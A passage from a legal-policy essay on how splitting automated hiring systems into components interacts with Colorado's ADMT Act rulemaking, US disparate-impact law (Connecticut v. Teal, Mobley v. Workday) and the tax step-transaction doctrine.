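In *A view from DC*, an overview for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls these "nesting-doll definitions". They are also a little circular, since a procedural task is not a consequential decision if it doesn't materially influence one.

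The AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the March proposal for the replacement bill, had a narrower exclusion for procedural tasks. A task lost the exclusion if it contributed to a consequential decision. Every component of a pipeline contributes, so no part of a split system would have qualified for the exclusion. The change probably matters less than it seems to, because both versions cover only ADMT that materially influences a decision.

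The word "search" seems to leave a bigger gap than the legislature could have intended. It appears beside advertising and marketing, which suggests web search, but a recruiter who queries a CV database and gets a ranked list has also used a search tool. The platform that ranks job seekers for Barcelona's employment agency works in much the same way.

The first row of the table matters most for splitting. A summarising tool that qualifies under that row isn't ADMT, so the proviso in the second row never applies to it. The word "solely" partly serves the same purpose as the proviso, because a tool that also ranks people isn't used solely to summarise.

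The exclusion ends with the phrase "for human review of administrative processing". The "of" may be a mistake for "or", although the March proposal has the same wording. As written, the exclusion requires human review, so a CV parser that feeds a scoring program directly shouldn't qualify. With "or", the parser might qualify, since passing data from one program to another is arguably administrative processing. The EU's draft guidelines are similarly unclear about parsers.

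### Summaries and queues

A summary can influence a decision without including a score. The CV of the applicant whose three jobs lasted 11, 14 and 17 months could accurately be summarized as "three employers in three and a half years, none for longer than 17 months" or as "three and a half years' experience, most recently with her third employer". A recruiter who reads only summaries might reject her after reading the first but interview her after reading the second.

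The draft rules would help with summaries that contain judgements. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied them in August, defines an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the technology reaches. "Several short stays" would probably count, because "short" is a judgement. But the first summary above contains only facts, and its influence comes from the tool's selection of facts. According to the notice, the output of tools used solely to summarise also can't materially influence a decision under the Act.

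There is a reasonable case for leaving such summaries out of the law. A human assistant who takes notes on CVs can influence the recruiter in the same way, and a law that covered every summary would also cover much ordinary office software. Even the consumer and privacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay accept in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that using ChatGPT to summarise doesn't automatically bring a firm within the law, but they want the attorney general to confirm that asking it for a score or prediction does.

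A better test might be whether the decision-maker also read the original. Under one version of the rules in the August notice, it mattered whether she saw the primary evidence or only the tool's output. But that version applied only to tools that were already ADMT, so a pure summariser would still have escaped the rules.

Routing raises a similar problem. Suppose software sends 50 applications to the recruiter and 950 to a queue marked "later review", which nobody opens. The vendor could say that the tool only routes applications. That defense should fail because the tool had to classify each applicant to choose a queue, so it doesn't solely route, and because a queue nobody opens isn't for human review.

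In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asks the department to recognise that selecting cases for human review doesn't materially influence the human's decision. This is fair when a person then examines each case properly, as with flagged Dutch tax returns. But SIFMA also wants businesses to be able to refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, where it would be commercially unreasonable. The business would only have to state the criteria that led to the denial. The first argument doesn't cover an applicant whose application no one opens, and the second proposal would let the business refuse to have a person review it later.

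### Who answers for a component

The Act treats a firm as a developer if it develops a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" to form part of covered ADMT. The component doesn't have to influence a decision by itself. The vendor of a tool that only copies dates out of CVs could therefore be a developer if it sells the tool for use in an applicant-scoring system.

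A vendor isn't a developer if someone integrated its component into covered ADMT without the vendor's "actual knowledge". This protects the maker of an all-purpose text scanner, but it also gives vendors a reason not to ask what customers build, much like the credit agencies that Genicot worried about. The Act uses "knows or reasonably should know" in its definition of material updates, so a court will probably read "actual knowledge" strictly. The Act also doesn't say how specific the knowledge must be. A vendor that advertises its labels for ranking applicants and sells them to 500 employers surely knows that some of those employers rank applicants, but may not know which ones.

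It is also unclear what a component maker must do once it counts as a developer. A developer must provide documentation to each deployer of covered ADMT "developed by the developer". If the component isn't covered ADMT by itself, its maker has arguably developed only part of what the employer deploys, and may not have to provide the employer with documentation.

The August draft rules partly fill this gap by imposing duties on a "midstream developer", a firm that builds covered ADMT into its own covered product and sells the result. The firm must obtain the documentation for those components and pass it on. But the definition applies only if the component is already covered ADMT, so a simple labelling tool could fall outside it.

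An employer that joins the tools itself is only a deployer, because the Act's definition of a developer excludes firms that build a system for internal purposes. SIFMA wants the rules to confirm that a deployer doesn't become a developer by connecting a vendor's system to internal systems or setting business rules for it. It proposes a "single accountable deployer" that answers to the public, while vendors supply the information.

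Colorado's approach works better than the EU's in one respect. A Colorado employer has to tell applicants what it decided and what role the software played, which it can largely do without knowing how the models work, whereas an employer that becomes a provider under the EU AI Act has to document a system it can't inspect. But Colorado doesn't require anyone to test or document how the four tools behave together.

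Vendors have some liability they can't pass on by contract. In discrimination cases, Colorado courts must assign developers and deployers their respective shares of fault, and a contract term that shields a firm from liability for its own part in the discrimination is generally void. A developer isn't liable under this provision if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or contracted for.

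### Whether small outputs add up

The definition refers to "an ADMT output" in the singular. The job history label in the running example is worth at most 10 points out of 100. If an employer used ten labels of that size, each vendor could say its output was too small to matter, even though the labels together determined the whole score.

Under Colorado's general rules for reading statutes, the singular includes the plural, so a court could read the definition as "ADMT outputs". That reading would allow the court to consider the ten labels together but wouldn't require it to. Where a formula adds up the labels, it's simpler to treat the total as the output, but there is no total if a manager just looks at the ten labels and forms a view.

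How small is too small depends on the attorney general, whom the Act authorises to clarify "materially influence". The August notice offered two standards:

- **Standard 1:** an output is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It isn't de minimis simply because other factors played a more significant role.
- **Standard 2:** an output is de minimis if it isn't "a substantial factor". It may be de minimis if other relevant factors, independent of it, played a significantly larger role.

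The job history label would probably count under Standard 1, since full marks would have tied the applicant with the fiftieth candidate. Under Standard 2, its vendor could cite the other 90 points. The standard doesn't require the other factors to come from people, so each of ten small tools could escape by citing the other nine. This resembles New York's problem, although a system would have to be divided much more finely to exploit it.

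The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

Both standards include a presumption that makes it harder to escape the law by splitting up a decision. In the August wording, a score, classification or other inference is presumed to influence a decision if it is about the person, is consistent with the outcome, and either reached the decision-maker or was used to filter what she saw. Under Standard 2, the employer can rebut this with evidence that she independently analysed substantial other information, understood it, and had the authority to decide on that basis. If a list of applicants is sorted using ten labels and nobody opens the applicant's CV, the employer has no such evidence.

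A manager who reads all ten labels and nothing else is a harder case, because the other nine might count as "other information" when the question is about the tenth. The final rules could prevent this by excluding the output of other ADMT from "other information".

Crenshaw's account of the October draft mentions only outputs that the decision-maker reviewed. If the department has removed the wording about screening, the presumption would no longer clearly protect the people who need it most, those whose scores and CVs the decision-maker never saw.

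The disclosure rules could also help. The August draft requires the employer's notice to a rejected applicant to describe the role of human reviewers and of "other ADMT or similar systems", so the applicant would learn about the other components even if only one is covered.

### The dispute over the threshold

Business groups mostly argue that the statutory test covers too much. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complains that "non-de minimis" is a significantly lower threshold than California's. AFSA (2026), a consumer lenders' association, says Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even where independent factors drove the result. It says lenders often use a score as one input alongside documented policy rules.

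AFSA's description of lending is plausible, but it isn't a strong argument for Standard 2. Even if a score changes the outcome of only one application in ten, it matters to that applicant. The Act requires only that the lender tell the applicant about the score and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review.

The statute's wording can support either standard. "De minimis" ordinarily means trifling, which favours Standard 1. But the Act already excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" in a separate sentence, so "de minimis" should perhaps exclude something more, which favours Standard 2. Standard 1 seems the more natural reading, because legislators often repeat themselves and calling every factor that is less than substantial "de minimis" strains the term's ordinary meaning.

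Crenshaw supports Standard 2 but objects to the presumption, which he says "conflates correlation with causation". It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. He has a point, especially in hiring. If the recruiter ignored the ranking and picked all ten people from the lower 950, 940 of her 990 rejections would still match a low rank.

In practice, though, the presumption would apply mainly to the right cases. If the recruiter reads the top 50 CVs and picks 10, the tool ranked the other 40 highly, so their rejections don't match its output and the presumption doesn't arise. It does arise for the 950 whose CVs she never opened, and the employer can't rebut it. An employer whose recruiter read all 1,000 could rebut it with her notes. Keeping those notes costs money, but only the employer can keep them.

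Another of Crenshaw's requests would do more to encourage splitting. He wants the department to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that they exercise no discretion. That could exempt the employer's formula, and covering the formula is the easiest way to regulate the four-label system as a whole.

In July, the consumer groups supported the definition of "materially influence" and worried more about a human acting as a final "rubber stamp". They were less satisfied with the draft rules. At the 26 October hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

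### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rules on material influence are optional. Neither set appears to have been finalized by early December 2026. At the October hearing, business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and a tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. SIFMA wants enforcement to start in 2028. Crenshaw reports that the department has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, so an employer that split its system without thinking about the law probably faces little risk of enforcement in 2027.

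*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. But xAI sued over the 2024 Act, and the attorney general agreed to the stay before the new law existed, so it isn't clear that the stay would delay enforcement in January.

The Act's starting date does not depend on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional on that. If the rules on material influence are late, the two-part test will apply without either standard or the presumption, and a court would have to decide whether ten small outputs together materially influence a decision.

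## Staged hiring in US discrimination law: Connecticut v. Teal and Mobley v. Workday

The EU, New York, California and Colorado rules apply only to certain tools or decisions, but US employment discrimination law has no comparable threshold for software. An employer can be liable for a hiring practice whether a language model, a spreadsheet or a clerk applies it, so the law still applies if the employer splits a system into parts. But splitting can change what a rejected applicant can prove, because a court can measure each stage of hiring or the whole process, and the two measurements sometimes produce opposite results.

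### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer violates it by treating someone worse because of one of these traits. An employer can also violate it unintentionally by using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another, which is called disparate impact.

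The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had confined Black employees to its labour department. From 1965 it let people transfer out if they had a high school diploma or passed two aptitude tests. The rule was the same for everyone, but it kept out a disproportionate number of Black workers, and the company hadn't shown that the rule was related to job performance. Under *Griggs* and later cases, the applicant must first show that a practice has a significantly discriminatory effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job. The applicant can still win by proving that this justification is a pretext.

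Federal agencies set a numerical threshold for the first step in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines. As in New York's audits, they compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and they generally treat a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test. A small employer can fall below 0.80 by chance, while a ratio of 0.90 across 50,000 applicants may be too low to be due to chance.

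### A fair total and an unfair test

Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had worked for almost two years as provisional supervisors in Connecticut's welfare department. They had to pass a written test in December 1978 to keep the posts, and they failed it. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the test's effect on Black candidates, who scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates.

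The four sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. An appeals court thought the state had also applied an affirmative-action programme, but the state disputed this. The figures below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), except for the third row, which follows from the others.

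| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed it | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, out of those who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths guideline, but the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, and the trial court agreed.

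The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. Teal lost the opportunity to compete when she failed the test, and promoting other Black candidates didn't restore it. Brennan cited an earlier case in which an employer's refusal to hire women with preschool children was unlawful even though 75 to 80% of the people it hired for the job were women.

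The ruling didn't ban the test. Connecticut could still defend it by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

In the running example, this means a balanced result at a later stage doesn't excuse a disparity at an earlier one. If the sorted list puts few women in the top 50, the women ranked below 50 still have a claim, even if the recruiter compensates by choosing five women among her ten.

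Justice Powell's dissent makes a good argument. An applicant who alleges disparate impact asks the court to infer from what happened to her group that the same barrier harmed her, without proving that anyone treated her unfairly as an individual. Powell thought that someone who relies on group figures from one stage can't object when the employer produces group figures for the whole process. The majority's best answer is that the two sets of figures measure different things. If the harm is exclusion from the competition, it happens at the test, and what the state does afterwards with the people who passed doesn't change it.

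Powell also predicted that some employers would respond by dropping tests or adopting quotas. Others, he wrote in a footnote, could merge the test result with other factors into one overall decision, and then only the final outcome would count. *Teal* therefore gives an employer a reason to combine steps when one test has a disparate impact but the overall results do not. An AI law with a threshold for each tool creates the opposite incentive, to divide the decision.

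### Three stages at 0.85

An employer has the opposite incentive when the disparity across its whole hiring process is larger than the disparity at any single stage. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and at each of three stages, half of the remaining men and 42.5% of the remaining women advance.

| Stage | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
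| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| CV screen | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Online test | 250 | 181 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 125 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths guideline, but the process as a whole falls well short of it. If each of k stages has the same selection-rate ratio r, the ratio for the whole process is rᵏ. For the whole process to reach 0.80, each stage needs a ratio of about 0.93 if there are three stages and about 0.98 if there are ten.

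The multiplication is exact as long as each ratio counts only the people who reached that stage. Testing each component separately, as FairNow did with Ashby's criteria, can miss a disparity in the combined result. Suppose two tests each pass half the men and half the women, so each has a ratio of 1. The same men pass both tests, so 50% of men get through. Among women, passing one test is independent of passing the other, so only 25% get through and the combined ratio is 0.50.

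Computer scientists study this problem as fairness under composition, the title of a 2018 paper by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento. They proved that combining individually fair algorithms doesn't always produce a fair system, and that careful design can make a fair system from components that look unfair. In a 2022 paper on multi-stage screening, Avrim Blum, Kevin Stangl and Ali Vakilian designed algorithms that adjust who advances at each stage so that qualified people from each group have the same chance of reaching the final interview, while wasting as few interviews as possible. Both approaches need someone who can see and adjust the entire pipeline, so four vendors who each see only one tool can't use them.

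Splitting also weakens the statistical evidence. Courts commonly ask whether a gap exceeds two or three standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. In the table, the gap is about 3.4 standard deviations at the CV screen and about 3.6 for the whole process. At the interview the ratio is the same, but the gap is only about 1.5 standard deviations because fewer people are left. With 100 men and 100 women at the start, even the CV screen would show a gap of only about one standard deviation, and no single stage would look suspicious.

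### When a court may combine the stages

Under the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies first check the total selection process for adverse impact and examine its components only if they find it. They would flag the process in the table, but would then find that each of its three stages passes.

Private plaintiffs face a similar difficulty. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to tie a disparity to a specific practice. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which kept that requirement but added an exception. If the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may analyse the process as one practice.

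This is a narrow aggregation rule. It fits a manager who reads several scores and forms a view without fixed weights, but it doesn't obviously fit the three stages in the table, since the employer knows who passed each one and an expert can separate them easily. An employer that keeps careful records of its stages may therefore be harder to sue over their combined effect than one that keeps none. That seems backwards, although good records also make it easier to prove that a particular stage caused the disparity.

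The four-label system is a closer case. Under an official memorandum on this part of the Act, courts may treat functionally integrated components of one test as a single practice. Its example is height and weight requirements that together measure strength. The four labels are likewise combined into one measure of suitability. A rejected applicant could also challenge the total directly, because the cut-off at about 70 points stops the recruiter from opening her CV. Or she could challenge a single label. Because the formula is fixed, an expert could, for example, rerun the ranking without the job history label and see who would have reached the top 50. Powell's merged decision is therefore less of an escape than it looked in 1982, at least if the merging follows a formula that someone can rerun.

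### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and that all of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

When screening is split between organisations, so are the evidence of discrimination and the responsibility for it. Suing the vendor they share can bring both back together. One rejection by each of 100 employers proves very little about any of them. But if the same software screened all 100 applications, the rejections begin to look like a pattern, much as if one employer had turned away 100 qualified people like Mobley. Judge Rita Lin accepted this comparison in the U.S. District Court for the Northern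 District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

Workday replied that it only sells software and isn't an employer. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a third party can be liable as an agent when an employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the third party uses people or software to do it.

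At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor isn't covered either, nobody appears to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin treated the vendor as the employer, which achieved a result comparable to SCHUFA, where the European court closed a similar gap by treating the score as the decision.

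Supplying software to an employer doesn't by itself make a company the employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Nor is the provider of the email service used to send the rejections. By Mobley's account, Workday's software was different because it recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

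Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination for lack of facts about intent. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it screens people who have already found a vacancy and doesn't find candidates for employers. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. At that stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true, so her ruling doesn't establish how the software works.

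### The problem of control

The theory is weakest on control. In ordinary agency law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect a vendor's model, let alone direct it. Lin even used the lack of tight control to distinguish an earlier case in which an appeals court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable. An employer can discipline its own managers, so suing them too adds little, but it can't discipline Workday in the same way.

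*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) addresses this problem by applying agency law's test of whether the principal has a right to control the agent, even if it rarely uses that right. A principal can meet this test without controlling the agent's professional judgement. An employer can reconfigure Workday's features, override a result or cancel the contract. This argument is plausible, but it may classify too many vendors as agents. Nearly every customer can cancel a contract, and nobody thinks that makes an email provider an agent. Workday differs from an email provider in the job the employer has handed over, which Lin also emphasised.

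Chang would treat the vendor of a tool that only makes recommendations as an agent if recruiters almost never override the tool, but not if they treat it as one input among several. This resembles the SCHUFA test and has the same weakness, since the vendor's liability would depend on how its customers use the tool.

Vendors may object that liability on this scale would cripple their industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have worked under similar rules for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. Colorado's restrictions on such contract terms will limit how far they can do so.

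### Labels, rankings and separate products

The next major ruling dealt with a tool much like one of the four labels. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that the tool doesn't recommend or screen out anyone.

Lin disagreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Lin reasoned that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting people, and that an applicant with a "low" match could count as someone the software had declined to recommend. People aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020 may join the age claim if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and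 either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. How much weight each employer gave the result doesn't matter at this stage.

Under that last point, many attempts to avoid oversight by splitting a decision would fail. Two tools that each carry 40% of the weight in a decision can escape New York's law, but under Lin's order, applicants whom either tool had marked down could join a claim against that tool's vendor.

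The skills tool in the running example would probably make its vendor an agent too, since "most of those listed" is similar to "good" as an output. The tool that only copies employment dates probably wouldn't, because Lin excluded applicants whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer alone had chosen, comparing this to an employer's own spreadsheet. Splitting the decision into the smallest subtasks could therefore free the vendor from liability, but the employer remains responsible for its formula.

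In July 2025 Lin also extended the group to applicants scored or screened with features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate technology platform. As Chang reads the order, membership of the group depends on what the software does in the employer's hiring process, not on its code base or brand. The group excludes a customer's applicants only if the customer received no scores or rankings, or didn't use the AI features to score or screen candidates. A vendor therefore can't reduce its legal exposure much by selling one screening service as several products.

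Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, and offered the figure as a reason not to notify anyone. People often describe the case as covering all of these applications, but the estimate includes applicants under 40 and people whom the AI never scored. Certification so far is preliminary. It lets Mobley's lawyers notify people who may want to join, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the evidence has been gathered.

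### The position in 2026

The case is still some way from trial. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law lets only existing employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law as Workday does, according to HR Dive (2026), and they may be right. If a higher court agrees with them, the age claim fails, whatever the software did. The race and disability claims rest on other statutes. In July, when the parties were still gathering evidence, Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Lin had declined to let Workday appeal immediately.

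The age claim also cannot rely on the 1991 Act's rule on inseparable elements, because Congress added that rule only to Title VII. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the stricter *Wards Cove* approach still governs age cases, so the plaintiffs must name a specific practice. They have named the AI recommendation system as a whole, and one of the main disputes will be whether it works uniformly across thousands of employers.

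A June 2026 ruling matters more for decisions split between organisations. Workday argued that its liability under California's employment discrimination law should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin held that a vendor is directly liable for its own conduct (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). An applicant doesn't have to win against the employer first. Since October 2025, California's regulations have also defined an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions through an automated system, "in whole or in part".

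Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it answers a disparate-impact claim less completely, because a tool can disadvantage older people through a graduation year or a long work history even if it is never given their age.

### Outcome data and federal support

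Discrimination law addresses harm after it occurs. Mobley says he has been applying for jobs through Workday since 2017, and no court has yet decided whether the software treated him unfairly. An employer covered by the EU's rules for high-risk AI would have to manage the risk of unfair treatment in advance.

It also depends on data about who succeeded and who didn't, broken down by group. Applicants don't have this data, and vendors may not have it in a usable form. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, and the parties may have to estimate ages from graduation years. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make it hand over the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that attorney-client privilege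 protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it. The ruling encourages vendors to test for bias, and to do so through their lawyers.

Applicants can avoid the data problem by suing over how a vendor collected and used their information, which doesn't require comparing success rates between groups. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring vendor, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They allege that Eightfold used AI to compile reports on them without their knowledge or consent and ranked them by "likelihood of success".

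Federal agencies could once have helped with the evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. In January 2025 it took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Powell had raised a similar worry about quotas in *Teal*. According to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths guideline.

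Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or stop individuals from suing. Chang adds that the agent theory never relied on the EEOC's guidance, because it comes from the statute's text and ordinary agency law. But a private plaintiff has to pay for experts and fight for records that an agency could demand. Employers may also collect less evidence, because the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). New York City's required audits are one of the few public sources of such evidence, and few employers have published them.

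## Tax law's step-transaction doctrine: separate steps treated as one

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a court may combine the stages of a hiring process only if they cannot be separated for analysis. American tax courts have gone further since the 1930s under the step-transaction doctrine. They combine steps even when each has its own date, paperwork and legal effect, if together the steps amount to a single transaction that the law taxes differently. The doctrine is an unusually well-developed aggregation rule, and its cases suggest what people would argue about if courts had to apply such a rule to AI.

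### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. In 1928 she wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend.

Instead, she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved, having done nothing else, and she received the Monitor shares, which she sold for $133,333.33.

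The tax statute let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to another company under the same control. Gregory's steps fitted that definition. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price minus a share of what her investment had cost, and the law taxed such gains at a lower rate. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, head of the federal tax agency (the IRS), taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend.

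Gregory lost in the Supreme Court in 1935. Justice Sutherland accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. He set aside her motive and asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Congress used "reorganization" to mean a plan to reorganize a business, and Averill had no business.

In the appeals court a year earlier, Judge Learned Hand had reached the same result in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) for slightly different reasons. The Commissioner had treated the middle steps as having no legal effect. Hand thought the steps were all real, but that together they weren't what Congress meant by a reorganization. A sentence can mean more than its separate words, he wrote, "as a melody is more than the notes". Hand's reasoning suits AI better than the Commissioner's, because a tool that labels CVs really does label them. A regulator who followed Hand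 could treat the whole arrangement as a ranking system without calling the tool a sham.

### One building, two possible tax bills

Court Holding Company owned a single asset, an apartment building in Florida. Minnie Miller held 48 of the company's 50 shares and her husband Louis held the other two. The company negotiated to sell the building to its tenants and their relatives, the Fines. Justice Black's opinion in *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Court Holding Co.* (1945) and the appeals court's earlier opinion set out what happened next:

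1. The two sides agreed orally on a sale, at a price of $54,500, and met on 22 February 1940 to put it in writing.
2. A lawyer warned that the company would owe a large income tax, and the company told the buyers that it couldn't go through with the sale.
3. On 23 February the company gave the building to the Millers in exchange for all their shares, which emptied the company.
4. On 26 February the Millers signed a contract to sell the building to Mrs Fine for the same price and on nearly the same terms. The parties put $1,000 that the tenants had already paid towards the price.

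At the time, a company owed no tax when it handed property to its shareholders, however much the property had gained in value. Only the shareholders owed tax, on their own profit. If the company itself sold the building, it paid tax on the gain, and the shareholders then paid tax on what they received.

To see the difference, suppose the building and the Millers' shares had each cost $24,500, the company's tax rate was 20% and the Millers' 15%, and there were no mortgages. All the figures in this example except the price are invented.

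| | Steps as labelled: the Millers sell | Steps joined: the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain | None | $30,000 |
| Company's tax | None | $6,000 |
| Value that reaches the Millers | $54,500 | $48,500 |
| Millers' gain | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Millers' tax | $4,500 | $3,600 |
| Total tax | $4,500 | $9,600 |

The building, buyer and price are the same in both columns, but the tax more than doubles because the second column includes one more taxpayer.

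The Millers won in the appeals court, where Judge Sibley reasoned in *Court Holding Co. v. Commissioner* (1944) that the owners could lawfully sell in either of two ways and had chosen the cheaper one in time. Florida law didn't enforce oral agreements to sell land, so the company had never been bound, and it no longer owned the property when the Millers signed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Black wrote that "the transaction must be viewed as a whole", from the first negotiations to the sale, and that the company couldn't turn its own sale into someone else's by passing the title through the Millers.

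Sibley's point about the two routes remained valid, however. In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), a cooperative wanted to buy a small power company's equipment, but the company refused because of the tax. Its shareholders then offered to take the equipment out of the company and sell it themselves, and the cooperative agreed. The Supreme Court let them pay the lower tax. The main difference between the cases was that the power company had never negotiated a sale of its own, whereas Court Holding had already agreed on the price.

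This distinction is rather fine, and it benefits people who take legal advice early. The Millers missed that benefit because they called their lawyer a few months too late. Applying the same distinction to AI would mean treating an employer who designed a split system from the beginning more leniently than one who split up an existing model, although applicants would notice no difference.

Attribution also depends on what each party owns. In *Martin Ice Cream v. Commissioner* (1998), the IRS wanted to attribute a shareholder's sale of distribution rights to his old company, as the Supreme Court had done with the sale in *Court Holding*. Judge Beghe refused, because the rights rested on the shareholder's personal relationship with the founder of Häagen-Dazs and had never belonged to the company.

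Congress eventually addressed the Millers' route with a simpler rule. Since 1986, a company has generally owed tax on the gain when it distributes property in a liquidation, so the two columns would now show about the same tax. If both routes are taxed the same, nobody needs to argue about whether to treat the steps as one. An AI law could have a similar effect by covering any scoring of applicants, with or without AI, but it would then apply to many more employers.

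### Three tests for joining steps

Courts have developed three tests for when to join steps, and they don't always agree on which to use.

Under the binding commitment test, the strictest version of the doctrine, a court joins two steps only if someone was legally obliged to take the second when the first took place. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone had moved part of its business into a new company. In 1961 it offered its shareholders the right to buy about 57% of the new company's shares, and in 1963 it offered them the rest. The shareholders could avoid tax on the first offer only if the two counted as one distribution. The Supreme Court treated the offers as separate because Pacific had said it expected to make a second offer but had not bound itself to make one.

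Under the mutual interdependence test, a court joins steps if the legal relations created by one step would have been fruitless without the others. The Tax Court applied the test in *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948). Investors had exchanged the assets of a failed carmaker for shares in a new one. A couple of months later, they agreed that underwriters could earn some of those shares by selling other stock to the public. The court treated the exchange as separate because the exchange would have made sense even if the underwriters had sold nothing.

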